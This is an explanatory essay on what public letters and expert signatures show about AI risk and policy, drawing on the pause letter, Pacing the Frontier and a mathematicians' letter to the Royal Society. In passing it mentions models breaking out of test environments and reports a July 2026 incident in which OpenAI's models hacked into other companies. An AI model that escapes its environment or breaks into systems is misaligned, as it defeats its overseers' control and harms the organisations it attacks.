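# Public Letters and Expert Opinion as Evidence on AI Policy

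## What is a public letter evidence of?

A public letter, or open letter, is a published statement or petition that people, called signatories, endorse by adding their names. In AI, the practice dates to the mid-2010s, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, began collecting signatures. Its running list, *FLI Open Letters*, shows 34,378 signatories for a letter on autonomous weapons and 11,251 for one on research priorities. Since 2023, the best-known letters have been about the development of AI itself, above all its speed. Some signatories want a pause, some want governments to build the means to slow development later, and others want advanced models left open for anyone to use.

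Most people learn of these letters from a headline that gives the number of signatories. Whether that number should change anyone's mind depends on exactly what claim the signatories endorsed, and on whether they would have signed just as readily if that claim were false.

### Five letters about AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

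Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center lists names without a total, but DigitalRosh's *Statement on AI Risk* puts the number at more than 350. According to TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn*, only AI scientists and "notable figures" could sign.

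The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble sets a higher bar, "essentially all cognitive tasks", so there are two readings of what the ban would cover. The signatories range from Bengio and Hinton to Prince Harry, the media figure Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025, and its tally reached 134,015 in 2026.

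Two more letters followed within a week of each other in July 2026. The first concerned open-weight AI models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, modify and run. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, asks US policymakers to widen access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. Its signatories are companies and other organisations. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25. Ten days later there were more than 270, and Microsoft has since closed the list.

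Employees of the leading AI companies published the second letter on 28 July. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) fear that once AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, progress may outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. It does not demand an immediate slowdown, although the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests that it does. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories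 and reported that "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

These totals are not comparable, because a six-figure petition open to the public, a list of organisations and a list of employees count different things. Outsiders also cannot check every name. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and the Future of Life Institute uses email verification, spam filters and a vetting team. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 267 were anonymous, according to the GitHub user akrolsmir's plain-text copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

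### Three kinds of claim

A letter may bear on whether a danger exists, what a policy would cause, or whether somebody ought to adopt that policy. "AI could escape human control" is a claim about a danger. "A six-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe" is a claim about a policy's effect. Both are factual claims, which are true or false regardless of what anyone wants, even if nobody yet knows which. "Labs ought to pause for six months" depends on values as well as facts. Two people could agree exactly on how much a pause would reduce the risk and how long it would delay new medicines, and still disagree about whether the lower risk is worth the delay.

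Most of the five letters mix these claims.

| Letter | The danger | What a policy would cause | What ought to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | AI that rivals humans poses profound risks | Implied: a pause of six months or more gives labs and experts time to agree on safety protocols | Labs pause, or governments make them |
| Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | Taken for granted: AI carries a risk of extinction | Nothing | The world treats the risk as a priority |
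| Superintelligence statement (Future of Life Institute) | The preamble lists concerns, from job losses to extinction | Nothing explicit | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it |
| Open-weights letter (Microsoft) | Open weights carry real risks, and so do closed models | Premature restrictions stifle competition or drive innovation overseas; openness helps defenders | Government widens access and holds back from early restrictions |
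| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated research may outrun human control | New tools give society the option to buy time | The US supports an international effort to build them |

The middle column has the least in it, but it matters most to anyone who wants to know what a pause would do. For example, the pause letter's notes list a dozen books and papers to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. On pausing, they give four examples of things society has already held back, including human cloning, but no account of the results.

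Agreeing that a danger exists does not commit anyone to a particular remedy. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, but apart from Elon Musk they did not sign the pause letter, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. Letters that seem opposed can also be compatible. The Next Web presents the two letters of July 2026 as opposites and says the companies involved changed their position within days. OpenAI did endorse both, but a person can consistently believe that open models help defenders and that the world needs some way to slow automated research. These beliefs would conflict only over a specific measure, for instance if slowing research required limits on releasing weights.

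Readers also mistake one kind of claim for another. The extinction statement is about priorities and contains no estimate of how large or likely the danger is. The Center nevertheless headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that Guterres also passed off the statement as the uniform view of experts, who were deeply divided over whether human-level AI would do harm and whether it would transform society at all.

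### The arguments and the names

A reader can learn from a letter by following its arguments, whose strength doesn't depend on whether anyone signed it. One argument in the open-weights letter is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. A reader can test this by checking whether open models in practice help the people who repair software more than the people who break into it.

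Readers can also learn from the fact that people signed. Moving towards a belief because other people hold it, and not because of their reasons, is deference. The extinction statement is a nearly pure appeal to deference, since its one sentence contains no argument and all its force comes from the names underneath. The Center for AI Safety intended this. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know it and know that others knew it too. The Future of Life Institute gives almost the same reason for its statement on superintelligence.

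Signatories therefore endorse only the letter's text. When the Future of Life Institute published a longer explanation of the pause letter, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it added that these answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. An organiser's further arguments may be good, but readers have to judge them on their merits.

The names on a public letter are evidence of more than the signers' opinions because people who know more than the reader are more likely to assert something if it is true than if it is false. An engineer who works with unreleased models can see whether they are speeding up research, and is more likely to sign a warning about it if they are. Fisher and Severini grant that deferring to AI experts seems sensible at first, since studies have repeatedly found that the public poorly understands how the technology works.

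The signatures on a letter and the arguments in it can overlap as evidence. If the signatories believe a claim only because of an argument printed in the letter, a reader who has already weighed that argument gains little from learning that a thousand other people found it convincing, except perhaps some reassurance that they haven't missed an obvious flaw. Signatures add the most evidence when the signatories have seen something the reader has not.

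### How much should a signature move a belief?

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, then gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and then a researcher at a leading lab signs a statement that they will. Suppose also that such a researcher would have a 60% chance of signing if the claim were true and a 20% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3. The reader's prior odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 3 gives posterior odds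 of 3 to 1, or 75%. A more sceptical reader who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would arrive at 3 to 9, or 25%, so the two readers would still disagree even though both updated correctly on the same signature.

The strength of a signature as evidence depends on the ratio between how likely the signer was to sign if the claim is true and how likely if it is false, not on how impressive the signer is. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that the chipmaker Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. If Nvidia would have signed the open-weights letter whether or not open models make AI safer, its signature has a ratio of 1 on the question of safety and should not change anyone's view, however well its engineers understand the subject.

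The ratio also depends on the claim. The 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are very strong evidence that many people inside the leading companies worry about automated research, because so many would hardly have signed otherwise. They are weak evidence that a pause starting tomorrow would reduce the risk of catastrophe, since nobody asked the signatories to endorse that claim.

Even when the wording fits the claim, four things can move the likelihood ratio back towards 1. The first is that a signer may not believe the claim. People sign for many reasons, and they read the same words differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence but described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

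A signatory may also be sincere but lack the knowledge to judge what the letter claims. The economist Christian Catalini reacted to *Pacing the Frontier* by asking, in The Next Web's report, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The answer depends largely on the Chinese government, and a person who trains language models may know no more about that than any other newspaper reader. Fisher and Severini have a related doubt about whether experts can judge the danger itself, because detailed knowledge of today's systems settles little about machines that do not yet exist.

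A public letter also lists only the people who agreed to sign, not those who read it and declined. If enough people could have signed, a diligent organiser may find a thousand signatories for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one.

Finally, signers may have copied their opinions from one another. Suppose two experts each reach the claim from their own evidence, and each signature has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratios multiply to 9, so a reader who began at even odds should end at 90%. If the second expert signed only because the first had, the combined ratio is still 3, and the reader should end at 75%.

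## What does a signature show about what the signatory believes?

A signature is a yes-or-no answer to a fixed text. Signatories cannot cross out the sentences they doubt, and nobody asks how sure they are of the rest. Someone who gives a pause a 55% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe counts the same as someone who is certain it would, or someone who only cares about the paragraph on regulation. Some signatories of the pause letter and of *Pacing the Frontier* have explained why they signed, and their explanations show how loosely a signatory's views can match the text.

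### What the pause letter asks people to accept

The pause letter of 2023 is only about a page and a half long, but it contains at least eight claims and demands that a person could accept or reject separately:

- AI systems that compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks.
- Labs are in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control.
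- Developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.
- All labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- Governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly.
- Labs and outside experts should use the time to agree on protocols that make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".
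- Developers and policymakers should speed up regulation, including new authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm.
- Society has paused other dangerous technologies and can do so again.

Few people would be confident in the whole list. Someone who thinks each of the eight items is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, should give only a 43% chance that all eight are right (0.9 to the eighth power). If people signed only when they agreed with everything, long letters would have hardly any signatories.

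The list also contains no prediction that a six-month pause would make anyone safer. On a strict reading, a sincere signatory must think pausing would be better than carrying on, but need not have a view on how much better or why.

Even an enthusiastic supporter of the pause could expect it to have little direct effect. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) welcomed the proposal but expected it to slow progress very little, because labs could keep gathering data and refining their existing models, then train the next one six months later with almost six months' more know-how. He valued the pause as practice, because he thought labs that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater.

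### Thirty-seven early signatories

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) is the main evidence from the time. Two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the first signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person, while others filled in questionnaires. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

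Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, described how people usually decide: "You weigh it up", and sign if the sentiment is right on average.

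In their questionnaire, Struckman and Kupiec asked separately whether people expected a pause and whether they wanted one. Many of their interviewees did identify with the call for a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe. The programmer James Koppel wanted a pause much longer than six months. He thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind would be reason enough not to try.

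Koppel was unusual in worrying most about extinction. The pause letter asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but a large majority of these signatories did not envision an apocalypse. Most mentioned job losses. Others talked about misinformation, fraudsters who clone voices, people who grow attached to chatbots, the power of a few companies, or the badly paid workers who label training data. They agreed that AI development was moving at the wrong speed, and none of them would have left it entirely to the free market.

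We can't infer from these findings what share of all signatories believed in the pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course. About three quarters of their emails brought no contribution, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures before it published the letter, and the thousands who signed later on their own may have believed in the pause more firmly. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public argument over whether a pause was possible, so some interviewees may have remembered being more sceptical than they were. The study does show that well-informed people signed without believing in the pause, and that they were not rare among the early signatories.

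Other signatories meant what the text says. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, wrote in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (2023) that he agreed with the letter and thought its measures very likely to be beneficial. He had considered what he saw as the two strongest objections. One was that China would overtake the West, which he thought very unlikely given the West's lead in models, chips and researchers. The other was that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so the next giant model would bring a sudden jump in ability. He doubted that this would outweigh the benefits. But he did not think the pause would happen either. Nothing on the list of signatories distinguishes his name from Vardi's.

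### Signing for other reasons

Many signatories expected no pause, but most of those in the study signed because they wanted to attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to alert regulators, who he thought would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more dependable, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". Reiner hoped to help people inside the companies. A manager who wants to delay a product can point to a well-known letter and look prudent instead of timid.

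John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason in 2026. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Researchers at two rival labs might each support slowing down if the other lab did too, but if each group believes the other wants to race, both will keep racing. A public list lets each group see the other's names and know that the other has seen theirs. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various labs all see that the others also want to slow down. A person who signs for this reason has to be worried, but doesn't have to know which mechanism would work.

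People also sign to support their allies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, thought the pause letter did not go far enough but signed it as a step in the right direction. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, signed it but said he did not agree with everything in it.

A signature can also be a bargaining move. If activists demand a moratorium, a new regulator looks like a moderate compromise, so someone who only wants the regulator has a reason to sign a letter calling for the moratorium. Kwon's willingness to settle for attention to regulation comes close to this.

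All of these people thought something was wrong with the way AI was developing. Hardly anyone warns about something they consider harmless, so a signature on the pause letter is fairly good evidence that the signatory was worried about the speed of AI development. It is much poorer evidence that they thought a six-month pause would help, especially because a pause was unlikely. A person who is sure that no pause will follow has little reason to work out how one would affect competition with China or the next generation of models, and can sign without an opinion on either.

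The decision not to sign is just as hard to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, was glad that people were signing the pause letter. He refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and he published much stronger demands in *Time*. Soares endorsed those demands but signed the letter anyway. The two men agreed about AI but disagreed about whether to sign a letter that asked for too little.

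Others favour a letter's main demand but object to a clause. Mowshowitz worried that requiring confidence in a system's positive effects would come close to a ban, since hardly any new technology could pass that test. He also disliked how the pause letter grouped job losses with human extinction, which he thought called for very different responses. Someone who shares these objections has to decide whether the main demand outweighs them, because the form doesn't let signatories record exceptions.

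### Seventy comments on one text

*Pacing the Frontier* let signatories add a personal comment, and 70 of the 1,134 people on the list had done so by the end of the first day, according to the plain-text copy. All 70 commented on the same request for tools to pace automated research.

Some signatories wanted to use the tools as soon as possible. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called the race deadly and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague David Clyde was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

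Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. Joseph Krisciunas, another OpenAI employee, gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he did not trust governments with such powerful technology.

The signatories even disagreed about what slowing down would do. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that an attempt to pace AI development would be extremely difficult and, without proper care, could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a carefully researched attempt over one that governments improvise in a crisis. So their signatures can't both be counted as evidence of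 a belief that slowing down would be beneficial.

They also did not all have the same thing in mind. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down meant moving more research and development into safety, not doing less of it overall. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported international work on the idea but wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would mean.

Sawyer, Hadfield and Gao all wanted someone to start building the tools, which is what the statement requests. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, therefore went a little too far when it concluded from the signatories' comments that signing doesn't mean agreement. The three disagreed about whether and when anyone should use the tools, and what would happen if they did, but the statement leaves those questions open. Only about 6% of the signatories left comments, and those with strong fears or reservations had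 the most reason to do so. The comments therefore show how widely opinions ranged, but not how many signatories held each view.

### More names or more content

This range was partly the result of careful drafting. Each claim added to a letter puts off some potential signatories, and hedging with "may" or "could" wins some of them back, so organisers have to choose between saying more and getting more signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), placed *Pacing the Frontier* on the "Pareto frontier" of this trade-off, meaning that its drafters could not have said more without losing signatures. They asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out how bad things might get.

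Soares went through the statement clause by clause and objected to its deliberate ambiguity. It says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take this to mean present-day trouble, such as models that break out of their test environments, while some signatories would mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a bolder word such as "stop" would have driven many signatories away. Nolan also found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the drafters may have had the unsettled politics of AI regulation in mind. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

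One advantage of a short, cautious text is that its signatories probably believe it. The extinction statement is a single sentence, so nobody could sign it while rejecting most of its content. Its signatories presumably thought the risk of extinction deserved priority, whether they put that risk at 1% or 50%.

*Pacing the Frontier* requires a slightly stronger belief, but still a modest one. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that the world will ever need to slow AI down can want the tools to exist, just as a building's owner installs sprinklers without expecting a fire. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

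The pause letter seems to break the rule, since it has more than 30,000 signatures despite its long and specific demands. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that this is because detailed demands put off people who sign only what they fully agree with, such as Yudkowsky, but not people who sign whatever points in roughly the right direction. Readers learned more from the extra detail about what the Future of Life Institute wanted, but not much more about what the signatories believed.

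### Callard's objection to petitions

In "Why Philosophers Shouldn't Sign Petitions", a 2019 essay in the *New York Times*, the University of Chicago philosopher Agnes Callard objects to the whole practice. She had refused to sign a petition against the deplatforming of philosophers for their views on sex and gender. A petition's list of names is meant to persuade readers by its length and the signatories' standing. Callard accepts that it is not always wrong to believe something because many people do, but calls it "always intellectually uninquisitive". Even when the majority is right, its size doesn't explain why the claim is true, which is what an inquiring person wants to know. A single expert can answer questions, but a crowd of them only creates pressure to agree. She would rather remove the names and leave the argument, so that opponents reply with a counterargument instead of another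 petition.

Callard was writing about philosophers, but her critics pointed out that her reasoning would also apply to other fields. A law professor replied in *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019) that citizens, judges and politicians need to know where specialists agree. He argued that one of the most important facts about climate change is that more than 90% of climate scientists believe human activity is causing it. Callard had compared philosophers who use petitions to doctors who use unsound procedures, and he answered that medicine depends heavily on consensus. He added that signatories must know the subject, and he signs only letters within his own academic fields.

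Her colleague Jerry Coyne, a biologist, made a similar case in *Philosopher: Do not sign petitions* (2019). Petitions usually contain arguments, which readers can still assess on their merits. If a hundred ethicists reach the same conclusion by slightly different routes, that is a reason to take it more seriously than if only one had, since a lone ethicist is easy to dismiss as a crank.

These replies are convincing when applied to people who have to act. A legislator who must vote next week cannot work through the research on AI alignment, and would be foolish to ignore what alignment researchers think. But the climate example supports surveys of specialists better than it supports petitions, because "more than 90%" is a share of a whole field, and a list of signatories gives no such share. Some signatures are also weaker evidence than others. Dave Garrow, who sided with Callard in a comment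 on the law professor's post, had noticed that certain academics appear on virtually every group statement and concluded that they will sign almost anything.

In The Outline's *We the undersigned would like philosophy to remain quite useless*, the philosopher Tom Whyman granted that a large number of believers is no argument for a claim, though he disagreed with Callard about nearly everything else. He still thought the number was relevant, but he corrected himself to say that it measures how many people "are willing to endorse" the claim by signing, not how many believe it. Struckman and Kupiec found that these could be quite different groups for the pause letter.

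Callard's point about single experts is stronger than her case against lists. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, added a long comment to her signature on *Pacing the Frontier*. She warned that badly designed limits could rely on arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks and hold back innovation, and she asked for measurable tests of risk instead. A reader can look into whether such tests exist and how well they work without knowing how many other people signed.

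## Do the signatories know about the effects of AI policy, and what do they stand to gain?

A signatory can believe every word of a letter and still be wrong. How much weight a sincere opinion deserves depends on whether the person is in a position to know, and on whether they would have said the same thing had it been false. Outsiders seem badly placed to judge this, because anyone who could check an expert's reasoning would hardly need the expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took on this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argued that a layperson who faces disagreeing experts still has five kinds of evidence:

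- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees, prizes and posts
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Public letters mainly show that the signatories agree, and how strong that evidence is depends on how independently they formed their opinions. The letters are a poor source of arguments. Goldman thought laypeople could notice when one side answers objections and the other ignores them, even if they couldn't follow the technical reasoning, but people who sign a letter rarely go on to answer objections.

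Readers can easily look up a signatory's credentials and misread them. Hinton and Bengio's citation counts show that other computer scientists rate their work on neural networks very highly, but there is no comparable measure of skill at predicting what a moratorium would do. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, because people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

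### Who knows what a pause would do?

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Trespassers are often confident, because they know enough to form an opinion but not enough to see what they are missing. Ballantyne adds that many important questions belong to several fields, so almost anyone who answers them alone is trespassing in at least one.

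Predicting the effect of a pause requires expertise from several fields. Machine-learning researchers are the best people to ask whether safety research would get far in six months without larger models to study, and whether the next generation would then arrive with a bigger jump in ability. Specialists in regulation and verification are better placed to judge whether companies would stop, and whether anyone could catch them if they didn't. Economists study where the money and engineers would go in the meantime, and scholars of China and of international relations study how the Chinese government would respond.

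Suppose a pause reduces risk only if four independent things go right, one in each of these fields. Two machine-learning researchers are both 95% confident about the machine-learning part. One gives each of the other three parts an 80% chance, which puts the chance that the pause will work at 49%. The other gives each of them a 50% chance, which puts it at 12%. Their whole disagreement comes from subjects in which neither has any training.

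A researcher accused of trespassing on another field could reply that nobody is an expert on AI pauses. Ballantyne considers this kind of defence, and it is partly right here. But people who have studied arms control or export bans know a good deal about how governments cheat and how companies find loopholes, and an AI researcher who ignores their work is guessing about questions they have studied.

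A more varied list of signatories doesn't solve the problem either. Hinton and Susan Rice both signed the superintelligence statement. Rice knows far more than he does about how governments behave and far less about neural networks. Each of them endorsed the whole text, so a reader can't tell which parts they knew about and which they took on trust.

### The mathematicians' letter

Forty-two mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, on 16 September 2026. All were Fellows or Foreign Members of the society. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and asked the society to declare an emergency. *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported almost 200 signatories a day later. Another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter in the following weeks, according to *Is AI an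 existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026).

These signatories are very well placed to judge one point, which is how quickly AI is improving at mathematics. They wrote that within three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions. Mathematicians know how hard those questions were and can check the answers. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, presented the letter as a reply to people who suspect AI companies of hyping their own products. He wrote that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*).

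*МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the letter by Коваленко (2026), reports the signatories' argument that AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a reason to take seriously the risks in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. The warning is reasonable, but mathematicians have no special insight into how far this progress extends to other fields. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers, which lets a model practise on an enormous number of problems. Hacking is similar, since a break-in either works or fails. Developing a biological weapon, however, also takes laboratory work, which is slow and often goes wrong for reasons that mathematical reasoning would not reveal.

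Extinction risk is further from the mathematicians' expertise. Luckhurst reports that they wrote after AI executives warned of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Their signatures aren't an independent source for that figure, so a reader who wants to know where it came from has to go back to the executives.

The signatories stayed within their expertise by making no claims about the effects of a pause. According to Коваленко's summary, the letter contains no regulatory plan and no proposal for a moratorium, so anyone who cites it in support of a pause is attributing to the mathematicians a view they did not express in it. The letter is good evidence that AI is improving very fast at mathematics, weaker evidence about other dangers, and no evidence about whether slowing down would help.

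The organisers also took care over conflicts of interest. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the signatories declare, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." This rule excluded Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, who supports the letter but has worked with the AI industry. It made the list more independent but kept out some of the mathematicians who have worked most closely with the companies. The signatories could still have a personal stake in AI policy, because AI may be about to take over much of what mathematicians do. Some of them might prefer it to develop more slowly even if it posed no danger to anyone else.

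### Intuition needs feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds without knowing how. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out where they disagreed, but largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to reliably indicate what will happen, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and experienced nurses meet these conditions to a useful degree, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. Experts' confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is trustworthy, because people can feel just as sure in an irregular environment as in a regular one.

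The effects of an AI pause meet neither condition. Nobody has observed the leading companies halt training by agreement, so nobody has had feedback on such a halt. The nearest examples each involve only one company. According to Axios, Altman said that the security breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked into other companies, forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, according to Nolan. These episodes might show how one company copes with an interruption, but not whether rivals would keep an agreement to stop or what safety researchers would achieve during the halt.

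Kahneman and Klein also noticed that the same professional can be skilled at some tasks and not at others, often without knowing where their skill ends. Someone who trains language models may be very good at predicting whether a training run will succeed, because they see the result within weeks and then try again. They might sound just as confident about China, where they have had no such practice.

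People may still have useful things to say about a pause. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can also reason step by step from comparable cases, such as the voluntary moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. But others can't judge that reasoning until it is written down, and a signature doesn't include the reasoning behind it.

### Track records on AI progress

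AI insiders have a better track record of predicting the speed of AI development than many people expected. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen.

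| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
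| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and several of them are his own. Other comparisons have found forecasters to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on a hacking test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The two findings are compatible because FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the following nine months, which forecasters who had been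 accurate about 2025 did not expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has compared experts and superforecasters more formally. In 2022 it asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks, including those from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It later scored them on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall. The AI experts did better on four measures of AI progress, giving on average about a 25% chance to what happened, while the superforecasters gave only about 10%. Both groups were too cautious. The institute now runs a three-year panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that tracks the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd drew partly on its data.

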